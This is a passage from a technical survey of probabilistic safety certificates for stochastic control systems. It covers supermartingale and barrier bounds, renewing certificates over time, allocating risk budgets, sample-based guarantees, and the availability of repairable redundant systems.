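Likewise, a gambler in a fair game who starts with 10 dollars and can't borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 100. A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, and the bound is Ville's inequality.

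A starting score below 1 would prove that the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever, which is impossible if every step carries at least a fixed chance of failure. In 2011, Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, therefore let the expected score rise by up to $c$ per unit of time, and called such a score a $c$-martingale. The argument hardly changes. After time $T$ the expected score is at most $V(x_0) + cT$, so

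$$P(\text{failure by time } T) \le V(x_0) + cT.$$

The same condition gives a lower bound on the mean exit time. Between the start and the moment of failure, the score has to climb from $V(x_0)$ to at least 1, and on average it can climb by no more than $c$ times the expected exit time. So $1 \le V(x_0) + c\,E[\text{exit time}]$, or

$$\text{MTTF} \ge \frac{1 - V(x_0)}{c}.$$

If the system has a positive probability of never failing, its mean exit time is infinite and the bound still holds. When the starting score is negligible, $c$ acts as a certified failure rate, because the chance of failure by time $T$ is at most $cT$ and the mean exit time is at least $1/c$.

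In principle, this method can certify the true mean life exactly. Let $m(x)$ be the true mean exit time from state $x$, and let $x_0$ be the state where it is longest. The score $V(x) = 1 - m(x)/m(x_0)$ starts at 0, reaches 1 at failure and rises on average at a rate of exactly $1/m(x_0)$, so the certified mean life equals the true one. An engineer who knew $m$ would not need a certificate, but an imperfect $V$ still gives a valid bound, and checking it requires looking only one step ahead from each state. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-Regular Verification and Control*, describe such certificates as locally checkable proofs and extend them to long-run requirements, such as returning to a set of states infinitely often.

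### Why the shape of the score matters

For the controller $dx = -kx\,dt + \sigma\,dW$, which pulls a quantity back towards its target, the certified mean life depends heavily on the choice of $V$. The expected rate of change of the score is $\tfrac12\sigma^2V'' - kxV'$, the same expression as in the equation for the mean exit time. For the quadratic score $V = (x/a)^2$ it equals $2k(s^2 - x^2)/a^2$, where $s$ is again the standard deviation of $x$. This is largest at the centre, so $c = 2ks^2/a^2$. With $k$ equal to 1 per second and limits eight standard deviations from the target, the certified mean life is 32 seconds, while the true mean life is about 390,000 years.

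The algebra is correct, and for some kinds of noise the answer is too. The expected change in a quadratic score depends only on the variance of the noise. Noise that did nothing for 32 seconds on average and then moved the system by $8s$ in one jump would have the same variance, and the mean life would then be exactly 32 seconds. To prove anything better, the engineer has to use the fact that large pushes are rare under a bell curve. An exponential score does this:

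$$V(x) = \frac{e^{qx^2/2s^2} - 1}{e^{qa^2/2s^2} - 1}, \qquad 0 < q < 1.$$

The best value of $q$ here is about 0.89. The last column of the table gives the starting score of a system that begins halfway to its limits.

| Score | Certified mean life | Starting score at $4s$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(x/8s)^2$ | 32 seconds | 0.25 |
| $(x/8s)^{16}$ | 39 hours | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Exponential, $q = 0.89$ | 16,000 years | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ |
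| Exact, from the true mean exit time | 390,000 years | $8 \times 10^{-11}$ |

An engineer can compare these certificates with the aviation limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour. A controller that acts 100 times a second takes 360,000 steps an hour, so the limit allows a failure probability of about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per step. For a one-hour mission, $V(x_0)$ plus the total allowed rise in $V$ must stay below $10^{-9}$.

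The starting score alone can use up this allowance. With the quadratic score, a system that starts at $4s$ has a certified failure probability of at least 25%, however short the mission. The starting score falls below $10^{-9}$ only if the system starts within about $0.00025s$ of the centre. With the exponential score, it can start anywhere within about $4.2s$, because that score stays close to zero over most of the safe set and rises steeply only near the limits. The starting score affects the certified mean life much less. A quadratic score of 0.25 reduces it by a quarter, which is small compared with the errors that come from $c$.

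Even the exponential score doesn't quite meet the target with limits at $8s$. Its certified rate is about $7 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, although the true rate is $3 \times 10^{-10}$, so the certified life is 24 times shorter than the true life. Moving the limits out to $8.3s$ would be enough. The true rate meets the target at just under $7.9s$, so the proof requires less than half a standard deviation of extra margin.

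### Finding the score by computer

In one dimension an engineer can choose $V$ by hand. In higher dimensions, Steinhardt and Tedrake's method searches for an exponential score of the form $e^{x^{\mathsf T}Sx/2} - 1$, where the matrix $S$ sets how fast the score grows in each direction. Cubic or higher terms in the exponent would make the expected score infinite under Gaussian noise. Proving that the required inequality holds at every point of a region is hard in general, so they replace it with a stricter condition on a polynomial. They then try to write that polynomial as a sum of squares, which can't be negative anywhere. Searching for the squares is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

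In one of Steinhardt and Tedrake's examples, a controller balances a pendulum upright, with 100 steps a second. The pendulum fails if it tilts more than 30° within an hour. They certified a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 for a fairly large region of starting states. Near the upright position, they used a simplified linear model to estimate the actual probability at about $10^{-10}$. They still consider the certificate close to the true answer for practical purposes, because most robotics engineers want to know which states a robot will succeed from 99% of the time, and the certified region is not much smaller than the actual one.

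The gap is a serious problem for an engineer with an aviation target. The score may rise by about 0.026 per step and has to reach about 31 million before the pendulum can fail. Dividing the first number by the second gives a certified rate of $8 \times 10^{-10}$ per step, about 300,000 times the allowance of $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$. The certificate therefore can't show that the pendulum meets the target, even though the pendulum would meet it if the estimate is right.

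Steinhardt and Tedrake also tested the method on the rimless wheel that Byl and Tedrake had analysed. They certified that the wheel has at most a 50% chance of stopping within 12,647 steps. By the bound on the mean exit time, this implies a mean life of at least 25,000 steps, compared with the 643,600 that Byl and Tedrake computed. But this result required approximating the effect of the random slopes as bell-curve noise. Without that approximation, the certified period fell to 50 steps, which is worse than a simple argument gives without a certificate. Calculating the flattest slope on which the wheel is sure to keep rolling, and the chance that the next stretch is flatter, gives a mean life of at least 313 steps.

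The method has the advantage of not needing a list of states. For a building with seven heated rooms, each check took about 17 seconds, and a search needs several checks. Steinhardt and Tedrake estimate six to seven hours for an earlier method that divides each temperature range into five bins.

### Designing the controller and the proof together

So far the controller has been fixed in advance. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, start from a target probability of failure and search for a controller that meets it. Their condition also takes account of the fact that a good controller pulls the score down harder when it is high:

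$$\text{expected rate of change of } V \le -\alpha V + \beta.$$

If $\beta$ is no larger than $\alpha$, then

$$P(\text{failure by time } T) \le 1 - (1 - V(x_0))\,e^{-\beta T}.$$

This bound equals the failure probability of a system that fails immediately with probability $V(x_0)$ and otherwise has a constant hazard $\beta$. Unlike $V(x_0) + cT$, it never reaches 1. Setting $\alpha$ to zero recovers the $c$-martingale bound. A separate formula applies when $\beta$ is above $\alpha$, but it is useful only over short periods.

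Searching for $V$ and the controller together is too hard for a semidefinite program, so Santoyo and colleagues alternate. They hold the controller fixed and find the best polynomial $V$, then hold $V$ fixed and look for a controller with small coefficients that satisfies the condition, adjusting $\beta$ until the bound meets the target. For a simulated nonlinear oscillator, this reduced the certified probability of failure to 10%, from 86% to 95% depending on the noise. In a simpler example with a target of 30%, raising the degree of the polynomial allowed a weaker controller to be certified, up to about degree 12. So at lower degrees, some of the control effort went into satisfying the proof rather than making the system safer.

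The bounds were loose even over very short periods. For a model of population growth over two time steps, Santoyo and colleagues used simulations to estimate failure probabilities of 0.6%, 5.1% and 11.8% at three noise levels. The corresponding bounds were 6.9%, 34% and 57%.

A robot can also enforce the condition while it moves, without a semidefinite program. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, describe safety by a margin $h(x)$, which is negative outside the safe set and never exceeds some value $B$. At each step, the controller makes the smallest change to the planned action that ensures

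$$E[h(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \ge \alpha\,h(x_k)$$

for a chosen $\alpha$ a little below 1. To bound the chance of failure within $K$ steps, define the score at step $k$ as $1 - \alpha^{K-k}h(x_k)/B$. It is never negative, it exceeds 1 after a failure, and the controller's condition keeps its expected value from rising. Ville's inequality then gives

$$P(\text{failure within } K \text{ steps}) \le 1 - \alpha^K\,\frac{h(x_0)}{B}.$$

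For a system that starts with the largest possible margin, $1-\alpha$ is the certified failure rate per step.

Controllers of this type often check the margin only at the expected next position, which is too optimistic because random movement in either direction brings the system closer to an edge. Cosner and colleagues add a correction for this movement. They simulated a four-legged robot on a path 1 metre wide, with $\alpha$ equal to 0.99 and a margin of $0.5^2 - y^2$, where $y$ is the distance from the middle in metres. In 50 trials of each controller, the one with the correction left the path least often and by the smallest distances. The formula's guarantee is much weaker, since its bound on the probability of leaving the path reaches 63% after 100 steps ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$).

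Meeting the aviation target with this margin would require $1-\alpha$ to be at most $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$. From the middle of the path, random sideways movement with standard deviation $\sigma$ reduces the expected margin by $\sigma^2$ however good the controller is, so $\sigma$ would have to be below 26 nanometres per step. The quadratic margin is again the cause. Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, prove a general version of the theorem in which the score can be a curved function of the margin. For a system that starts with 90% of the maximum margin, the straight-line score starts at about 0.1, while its eighth power starts at $10^{-8}$. The engineer must then calculate how fast the new score can rise.

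### A sharper bound when jumps are limited

Ville's inequality uses only the expected change in the score. Cosner and colleagues showed in 2024 that two further facts about the noise can give a much lower bound. In one step, the margin must never fall more than $\delta$ below its expected value, and its variance must be at most $\sigma^2$. An inequality due to the statistician David Freedman then gives

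$$P(\text{failure within } K \text{ steps}) \le \left(\frac{\xi^2}{\ell+\xi^2}\right)^{\ell+\xi^2} e^{\ell}, \qquad \ell = \frac{\alpha^K h(x_0)}{\delta}, \quad \xi^2 = \frac{\sigma^2K}{\delta^2}.$$

If the controller's condition is instead that the expected margin falls by at most $c$ per step, $h(x_0) - cK$ replaces $\alpha^Kh(x_0)$. One of the paper's comparisons uses a maximum margin of 10, 100 steps and a $\delta$ of 1. If $\alpha^Kh(x_0)$ is 5, Ville's inequality gives a bound of 50% whatever the variance. Freedman's inequality gives 10% when $\sigma$ is 0.2 and 0.3% when $\sigma$ is 0.1.

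The margin no longer needs an upper limit, so it can be the distance to an obstacle. Cosner and colleagues used this margin for a simulated two-legged robot walking around an obstacle. But the noise must have a largest possible jump, which rules out an untruncated bell curve.

Freedman's bound is less helpful over long periods because it does not account for the controller restoring a margin that has shrunk. Even if the expected margin never falls, the random changes accumulate as in a random walk. Certifying a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over the 360,000 steps in an hour would require a starting margin of about 3,900 times the standard deviation of a single step. The controller with limits at $8s$ has a margin of only about 57 times that standard deviation, yet its true failure rate is low enough.

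### Certificates learned from samples

All these methods require a formula for the dynamics, and most require one for the noise. Engineers who have neither can record the system's steps and look for a score that satisfies the condition on those steps. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) shows what this guarantees about unrecorded steps. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). With confidence $1-\delta$, from at least a fraction $1-\alpha_1$ of the states in the safe set, the system stays safe at the next step with probability at least $1-\alpha_2$.

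The confidence level describes the sampling of the data. If many engineers each collected their own data and applied the method with 99% confidence, at most about 1% of them would get a false certificate. A false certificate may give no protection, so 99% confidence in a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ is a far weaker guarantee than a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ known with certainty.

For a score with $m$ adjustable coefficients, the method needs

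$$N \ge \frac{2}{\alpha_1\alpha_2}\left(\ln\frac1\delta + m + 1\right)$$

recorded steps. Higher confidence is cheap because it enters through a logarithm. With 10 coefficients, going from 99% to a one-in-a-billion chance of a false certificate only doubles $N$. Small failure rates are expensive. With $\alpha_1$ at 1% and $\alpha_2$ at $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$, 99% confidence takes about $10^{18}$ steps, or 360 million years of operation at 100 steps a second. Wu and colleagues also give a method that repeats each recorded state many times, which reduces the number of different states. But the number of repeats grows as $1/\alpha_2^2$, so for very small rates it is worse.

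The exempt states are also a problem because, although they make up only 1% of the safe set by volume, a controller might spend most of its time in them. Wu and colleagues suggest applying the guarantee afresh at each step, but acknowledge that this doesn't cover every trajectory. Methods that cover longer periods usually require a known limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change between neighbouring states, and that limit is generally unknown for a system nobody can model. Wu and colleagues also question several earlier proofs in this field, including one that used the same samples at two stages of an argument that required fresh ones.

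Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, assume they know how their own car moves but not how the car in front will brake. They use 10,000 samples of the front car's acceleration to calculate how hard it is likely to brake, and limit their own car's acceleration accordingly. The guarantee covers ten steps of 0.01 seconds each, with a failure probability of at most 20% and 85% confidence. In simulation, 9,997 of 10,000 trials met the 20% limit. Without a correction for sampling error, only 52% did, because a rule that is right on average over all possible sets of samples can be wrong for the one set a car uses.

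The correction is small only if there are enough samples. For an allowed failure probability $\delta$ per step and a chance $\beta$ of a bad sample, the method requires

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}} < \delta.$$

Lee and colleagues' example needs at least about 4,300 samples. A target of $10^{-9}$ over an hour with the same confidence would need about $10^{30}$. The number grows with the square of $1/\delta$, so at low rates the method needs far more samples than a statistical test of the whole system. It suits limits of a few per cent per step, where it can be much less cautious than planning for the worst case. Their car allowed for braking of 2.1 metres per second squared on average, compared with 8 for a controller that assumes the hardest possible braking.

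### What a certificate assumes

The most precise certificates depend most on the noise model. With limits at $8s$, noise 10% stronger than assumed cuts the true mean life to 1,700 years, but the life certified by the exponential score with $q = 0.89$ falls to less than a second. Near the limits, the stronger noise raises the expected score faster than the controller can lower it. An engineer who learns of the stronger noise can compute a new score that certifies about 120 years. Starting with the more cautious $q = 2/3$ would certify only 88 years under the assumed noise, but still 51 years if the noise is 10% stronger.

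Weaker certificates can hold for a whole class of noise. The quadratic score's 32 seconds are valid for any independent noise with the assumed variance, including noise with rare jumps. Cosner and colleagues note that Freedman's bound also holds when the noise changes, as long as the limits on variance and jump size still hold. Sampling doesn't require a formula, but it still requires assumptions. Lee and colleagues treat the front car's acceleration in each hundredth of a second as independent of the last, although a driver who brakes hard usually keeps braking. They say their guarantee doesn't directly cover such dependence, or a change in how other people drive.

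The proof also applies only to the modelled dynamics. Steinhardt and Tedrake replaced the sine in the pendulum's equation with a polynomial, so their certificate strictly applies to a slightly different system. Cosner and colleagues' four-legged robot has 18 degrees of freedom, but their safety calculation tracks only its position and heading. They treated the difference between this simplified model and the full robot as noise, and estimated its size from 15 minutes of simulated walking. Their theorems also cover only the moments when the controller acts, so a system could leave the safe set and return between those moments without violating the bound.

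Finally, the certificate covers only the failures that the engineer defined the safe set to exclude, and only up to the stated horizon. The four-legged robot's margin depends only on its distance from the middle of the path, so a robot that fell over there would still count as safe.

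## Choosing and renewing the horizon of a certificate

A barrier certificate limits the probability of failure over a stated horizon, but many systems, such as power-grid controllers, have no planned end. Suppose an engineer certifies each hour that a controller has a 99.9% chance of staying safe for the next hour. If the controller actually fails in one hour out of a thousand, its chance of lasting a year is $0.999^{8760}$, or about 0.016%. For a 99% chance of lasting a year, the probability of failure per hour must be about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, almost 900 times lower. At that rate, its chance of lasting ten years is about 90%.

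*Safe Control in the Presence of Stochastic Uncertainties* (Chern, Wang and colleagues, 2021) notes that bounds based on supermartingales can be loose, so the controller may be much safer than its certificate. But an engineer who has only the hourly bound can't claim more than a 0.016% probability of staying safe for the year. Renewing the certificate doesn't reduce the risk by itself, because it only updates what the engineer knows, whereas a proof test leads to the repair of hidden faults.

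### Three promises

A promise of safety needs a starting state, a period and a probability. For a system that keeps running, it is easy to confuse three such promises:

- **One-off:** from its present state, the system will stay safe for the next $T$ hours with probability at least $1-p$.
- **Rolling:** at every later moment, the system will again stay safe for the next $T$ hours with probability at least $1-p$, from whatever state it has reached.
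- **Whole-life:** from its present state, the system will stay safe until it retires with probability at least $1-p$.

The rolling and whole-life promises each imply the one-off promise if the system has at least $T$ hours left to run, but the one-off promise implies neither of them. A rolling promise gives some assurance about the whole life, but the guaranteed chance of surviving $n$ periods shrinks to $(1-p)^n$.

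A whole-life guarantee doesn't imply a rolling one, because an unlucky system can drift close to its limits and have a poor chance of surviving the next hour. But such cases are rare. Ville's inequality applies to the continually updated probability that a system will fail before it retires, because the expected future value of that probability always equals its current value. If the lifetime risk is 1%, at most 2% of systems ever reach a 50% chance of failing before retirement.

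If the system never retires, the whole-life promise becomes a promise of safety forever, which unending noise usually makes impossible.

### What must hold at each renewal

The bound $V(x_0) + cT$ depends on the starting score, so the engineer can renew a certificate only if the current state meets the original starting condition. For example, a 99.9% guarantee for an hour might rely on a starting score of at most 0.0005 and an expected rise of at most 0.0005 per hour. After an hour the expected score may be as high as 0.001, so the system can be safe and still not qualify for renewal.

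Ignoring this condition can lead to a large overestimate of the chance of survival. For example, a machine might survive 99.9% of the hours it starts near the centre of its safe set, but end 1% of them near the edge, from where it has only a 95% chance of surviving the next hour and returning to the centre. Its average failure rate is then about 0.15% per hour instead of 0.1%, and its chance of lasting a year is about 0.0002%, roughly 70 times lower than the renewal calculation gives.

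*Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) gives a method for finding states from which an $N$-step safety guarantee can be renewed. For each state in the safe set, the method computes the highest achievable probability of staying in the set for $N$ steps, and it discards the states that fall short of the required probability. A path that ends in a discarded state no longer counts as a success, so the method repeats the calculation with the remaining states as the new safe set. When no more states drop out, the controller can keep the system among the remaining states for $N$ steps with the required probability. If it succeeds, the same guarantee holds from the state it reaches. If the system has finitely many states, the process always finishes, though it may leave no states.

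Under continuous noise, a rolling guarantee of some minimum chance of another safe hour cannot hold at every instant, because a system about to fail first comes arbitrarily close to its limits, where that chance is close to zero. The engineer can either check the condition only at scheduled renewals, and count the chance of failing that check, or accept a guarantee that holds on average.

### Dividing up a lifetime risk budget

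Another approach is to fix the total probability of failure $\delta$ for the whole life and give each period a share of it. The chance of failure in at least one period is at most the sum of the shares, even if the periods are not independent.

Equal shares are the simplest choice. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that they also give the highest guaranteed chance of completing every step, provided each step's limit holds for runs that have survived so far. The advantage is small. With a budget of 10% over two steps, equal shares guarantee a 90.25% chance, compared with 90.09% for shares of 9% and 1%.

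Unequal shares can save much more if some periods are more dangerous than others. Suppose a delivery robot's chance of failure in each hour is inversely proportional to the time it gives up for caution, and an hour in traffic is 100 times as dangerous as an hour on quiet paths with the same caution. The robot spends one hour of a ten-hour day in traffic. If each hour gets 10% of the risk budget, the robot has to be extremely slow in traffic. The best division gives the traffic hour 53% and each quiet hour about 5%, which cuts the total time lost by two-thirds for the same limit on risk. Unequal shares require extra computation, however. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) uses equal shares for one part of its budget, which adds some excess caution but leaves fewer variables to optimise.

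In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) apply the same idea to a proposed system for monitoring AI after deployment. The system tracks the expected harm from an AI system's data, hardware and model, each of which has its own limit. To keep the total probability of exceeding any limit within $T$ steps to $\delta$, the simplest rule allows each component a probability of $\delta/3T$ at each step. If $\delta$ is 1% and $T$ is 1,000, that is about 3 in a million, and the monitor's estimates of these probabilities must have errors smaller than that. They acknowledge that this accuracy must be established for each real system.

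Equal shares don't work for an unlimited life, because each share would be zero. The shares can instead shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Since $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, an engineer can allow period $k$ a probability of failure of

$$p_k = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2k^2}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}p_k = \delta.$$

For the controller from the earlier sections, which corrects most of a deviation within a second, the chance of failure in an hour is roughly proportional to $e^{-m^2/2}$, where $m$ is the margin in standard deviations. Setting this equal to $p_k$ gives $m^2/2 \approx 2\ln k$ plus a constant, so the margin grows only as $2\sqrt{\ln k}$. The table uses periods of one hour and a lifetime budget of 1%.

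| Time since the start | Allowed chance of failure in that hour | Required margin |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 0.6% | $5.4s$ |
| One day | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.5s$ |
| One year | $7.9 \times 10^{-11}$ | $8.2s$ |
| Ten years | $7.9 \times 10^{-13}$ | $8.7s$ |
| A century | $7.9 \times 10^{-15}$ | $9.2s$ |

The growth is slow but never stops. If the limits and the noise stay the same, the controller can widen its margin only by correcting harder. It would have to correct more than twice as hard within the first year and nearly three times as hard within a century. Real motors and sensors eventually can't support a stronger correction. A controller whose margin can't exceed $8s$ exceeds its allowance after about six months, even though its mean life is 390,000 years.

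The schedule also suits most machines poorly, because it allows 61% of the lifetime risk in the first hour and almost none later. An engineer who sets a retirement date can do better with a constant margin of $7.3s$, which keeps the total risk over 20 years to 1%.

### Controlling the long-term probability directly

A controller can also try to stop its future chance of survival from falling too low. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, define $F(x)$ as the probability that a system in state $x$ stays safe for the next $H$ units of time. At each moment, the controller must choose an action for which

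$$\text{expected rate of change of } F \ge -\alpha\big(F - (1-\epsilon)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated probability of failure and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $F$ is above $1-\epsilon$, it may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches that level. If it is below, it must rise on average. Taking the average over all possible runs gives

$$E[F(x_t)] - (1-\epsilon) \ge \big(F(x_0) - (1-\epsilon)\big)e^{-\alpha t},$$

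so an average that starts above $1-\epsilon$ stays above it. Wang and colleagues call the condition myopic because the controller looks only an instant ahead. The long-term information is in $F$, which a computer can work out in advance from simulations or from an equation that Chern and colleagues derived.

In the experiments, a single quantity started at 3 and had to stay above 1, while the ordinary controller pulled it towards 0. The horizon $H$ was 10 and $\epsilon$ was 0.1. Wang and colleagues first made each method take the riskiest actions that its safety condition allowed, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The expected value of $F$ stayed close to 0.9 under their method but fell under three existing methods that control only the next instant or step. In a second test, each method intervened only when the ordinary controller broke its condition, and the new method again kept the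 system safe most often. The comparison covers one simple system and one choice of settings for each existing method, so it shows how risk can build up when a method looks only one instant or step ahead, but doesn't show that the existing methods would fail with more cautious settings.

The resulting rolling guarantee holds only on average. A system with $F = 0.8$ half the time and $F = 1$ the other half satisfies it, so the operator of a particular machine should check $F$ for that machine's current state. The guarantee also covers only one window at a time. If 10% of the surviving systems failed in each window, only 35% would last ten windows.

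The theorem assumes that the controller can always satisfy the condition, which isn't true after a failure. $F$ is zero outside the safe set, including in all the neighbouring states, so no action can make it start to rise. If failures are permanent, the average can't stay at 0.9 forever in any case, because each failed system counts as zero and persistent noise eventually makes every system fail.

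### Limiting the number of bad steps

Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, set a budget for bad steps instead of probabilities. Their safety margin $h$ is a self-driving car's distance from a pedestrian, minus a required minimum. From one step to the next it satisfies

$$h_{k+1} \ge \mu h_k + c\,r_k,$$

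where $\mu$ is slightly below 1, $c$ is a positive constant and $r_k$ measures how much the car's action helps. In a good step, $r_k$ is at least $g$. In a bad step it may be negative, but never below $-b$. At most $M$ steps in any window of $W$ may be bad.

The worst order is for all the bad steps to come last, when the car has no time left to recover. Even then, a car that starts the window safe will end it safe if

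$$b \le \frac{\mu^M(1-\mu^{W-M})}{1-\mu^M}\,g.$$

With $\mu = 0.95$ and a window of 20 steps, the car can tolerate five bad steps if each does at most 1.8 times as much harm as a good step does good. If ten steps may be bad, that limit falls to 0.6 times. When the budget runs out, the car switches to a more cautious controller that limits the average of the worst outcomes in a sample.

This guarantee contains no probability of failure, because it assumes that no step is worse than $-b$. The controller enforces that limit for sampled positions of the car and the pedestrian, but the true positions may be worse than any in the sample. In the hardest simulations, where the car's estimate of the pedestrian's position was uncertain by 5 metres, 94–96% of 300 trials ended without a collision. With a 95% chance of avoiding a collision in each encounter, about half of such cars would collide within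 14 encounters.

### Reasons to renew early

Some changes invalidate a certificate before its horizon ends. Banerjee and Raju list software updates, new data, modified hardware and changing surroundings among the ways AI systems change after deployment. A software or model update replaces the controller the proof covered, so the engineer needs a new certificate before deploying the new version.

Changes in the surroundings usually come without notice. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a method that tries to anticipate them for a simulated car. A program summarises the conditions of each driving episode, such as traffic density and how aggressively others drive, and forecasts them for at least ten episodes ahead. It uses the forecast to set the car's safety constraints, with an allowance for error based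 on a sliding window of recent episodes. The method substantially reduced collisions, including at levels of change absent from the training data.

A sliding window follows slow changes better than sudden ones. Suppose the window holds 100 episodes and the allowance covers 95% of the errors in it. After five episodes with very large errors, the allowance is still no larger than the largest ordinary error. It becomes very large only after a sixth. A single large forecasting error should therefore prompt an immediate check.

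Ordinary operation can also show that the noise model is wrong. Ten minutes of data from the controller with limits at $8s$ are enough to estimate $s$ to within about 3%, so the operator would notice noise 10% stronger than assumed long before a failure. Rare shocks don't show up in such an estimate, but a near miss may reveal them. Under the noise model, the system reaches $7s$ about once in 250 years. If it does so in its first month, the engineer should withdraw the certificate even though nothing has failed.

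Frequent checks need their own risk budget. A test with a 1% chance of a false alarm, repeated every hour, gives about 88 false alarms a year, and operators may start to ignore them. Banerjee and Raju describe newer monitors whose risk bounds hold simultaneously at all times, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. One way to achieve this is to give successive checks shrinking shares of the risk budget, such as $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$.

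### When renewal fails

A system that doesn't qualify for renewal may still be safe, and its operator may have time to act. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the chance of staying safe under the present controller from the best chance under any controller. If only the present controller's chance is too low, the system should switch to a better controller. If even the best chance is too low, the operator has to change something else, for example by reducing the load or ending the task, or knowingly accept a higher risk, which Wang and colleagues' method can quantify.

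Shortening the horizon can make renewal look successful without making the system safer. A machine that no longer qualifies for a 99.9% chance of running without failure for an hour may still qualify for 99.9% over six minutes. But ten such periods allow about a 1% chance of failure per hour, ten times the original limit. An operator who shortens the horizon should therefore reduce the allowed probability of failure in proportion.

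Tomashevskiy's car takes a conservative fallback action when it finds no action that meets its constraints. This fallback needs its own safety case, since braking hard in fast traffic, for instance, can cause a collision. It also has to begin early enough, as Chang and colleagues warn that switching controllers can't guarantee recovery once a car has left the safe set and no available action leads back. If a controlled stop takes ten minutes, a one-hour certificate should cover the stop as well as normal running, and the operator should try to renew it by the fiftieth minute.

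## Failures that can be repaired and failures that cannot

After a controlled stop, the operator can fix the machine and start it again, and the same is true after many outright failures. Such a machine alternates between working periods and repairs, and its owner usually wants to know what share of the time it will be working. Engineers call this share availability. If working periods last $U$ hours on average and repairs last $D$, then in the long run

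$$A = \frac{U}{U+D}.$$

A pump that runs for 1,000 hours on average and takes 10 hours to repair has an availability of 99%. *Availability* (Adams, 2016), a short NASA guide, separates inherent availability, which counts only repair time as downtime, from operational availability, which also counts planned maintenance and delays in getting parts and staff. If each repair also involves a 48-hour wait for a part, the pump's availability drops to 94.5%.

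Availability doesn't show how downtime is spread out. A power supply with an availability of 99% might fail for 36 seconds every hour or for three and a half days once a year. The contents of a freezer would survive the short interruptions but spoil during the long one.

Mean time between failures is a natural measure for a repairable pump because the pump runs again after each repair and eventually fails again. Some engineers count only the working time between failures and others include the repair time, but the difference is small when repairs are short. A machine that cannot be repaired fails only once, and its long-run availability is zero however long it lasted. The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015) uses different measures for repairable systems, non-repairable systems and "one-shot" systems, which have to work only once.

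### Two units and a repair crew

Repair can also prevent failures of the whole system. Suppose two identical units run side by side, either can do the whole job, and each has a constant failure rate $\lambda$ of $10^{-3}$ per hour. Without repair, one fails after 500 hours on average and the survivor lasts another 1,000, so the pair's mean time to failure is 1,500 hours, only 50% longer than that of a single unit.

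Now suppose a crew starts repairing the failed unit at once and takes 10 hours on average, a repair rate $\mu$ of 0.1 per hour. Li (2016), in *Reliability Calculation of a Parallel Redundant System with Different Failure Rate & Repair Rate*, derives

$$\text{MTTF} = \frac{3\lambda+\mu}{2\lambda^2} = 51{,}500 \text{ hours}.$$

Li calls this an MTBF, but the model ends when both units are down, so it is the mean time to the system's first failure. The gain is this large because the surviving unit has only about a 1% chance of failing during a repair, so the pair goes through about 101 single-unit failures before one of them becomes a complete failure. Each cycle of failure and repair takes about 510 hours.

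The pair's mean life rises in proportion as repairs get faster. In a guide to PTC's *Active Redundant Systems*, the same pair lasts a million hours with half-hour repairs. Variation in repair times matters much less. *Reliability Considerations for a Two Element Redundant System with Generalized Repair Times* finds that the gain depends mainly on the failure rate multiplied by the mean repair time. If every repair took exactly 10 hours, the mean life would be about 51,250 hours, almost the same as when repair times vary around a 10-hour mean.

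All of this assumes that someone notices the first failure. If an alarm misses 1% of first failures, and the failed unit then stays broken until the other fails too, the mean life falls by about half, to 26,000 hours. If the alarm misses 10%, it falls to 5,600 hours, and if it misses all of them, it falls back to 1,500. This is why aviation rules limit how likely a hidden failure may become between checks.

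Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, consider two disks that hold the same data. Each disk silently corrupts something about once in 280,000 hours. They calculate a mean time to data loss of 32 years if nobody checks for damage, and 6,129 years if the disks are checked three times a year, so that a fault stays hidden for two months on average. The formula for a repairable pair gives about 48 and 3,100 years instead, because it counts first faults on both disks and includes the surviving disk's remaining life. By either calculation, regular checks make the data last far longer without any improvement in the disks. The gain shrinks if the disks tend to fail together. When Baker and colleagues assume that one fault makes the next ten times as likely, their figure of 6,129 years drops to 613.

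### Leaving the safe set and coming back

Control engineers make a similar distinction. *Generalizable Physics-Informed Learning for Stochastic Safety-Critical Systems* (Wang, Chern and Nakahira, 2024) studies the exit time of a system that starts inside the safe set and the recovery time of one that starts outside it. The recovery time is the time until the system first reaches the safe set, so the probability of recovery by time $T$ includes cases where the same noise then pushes the system out again.

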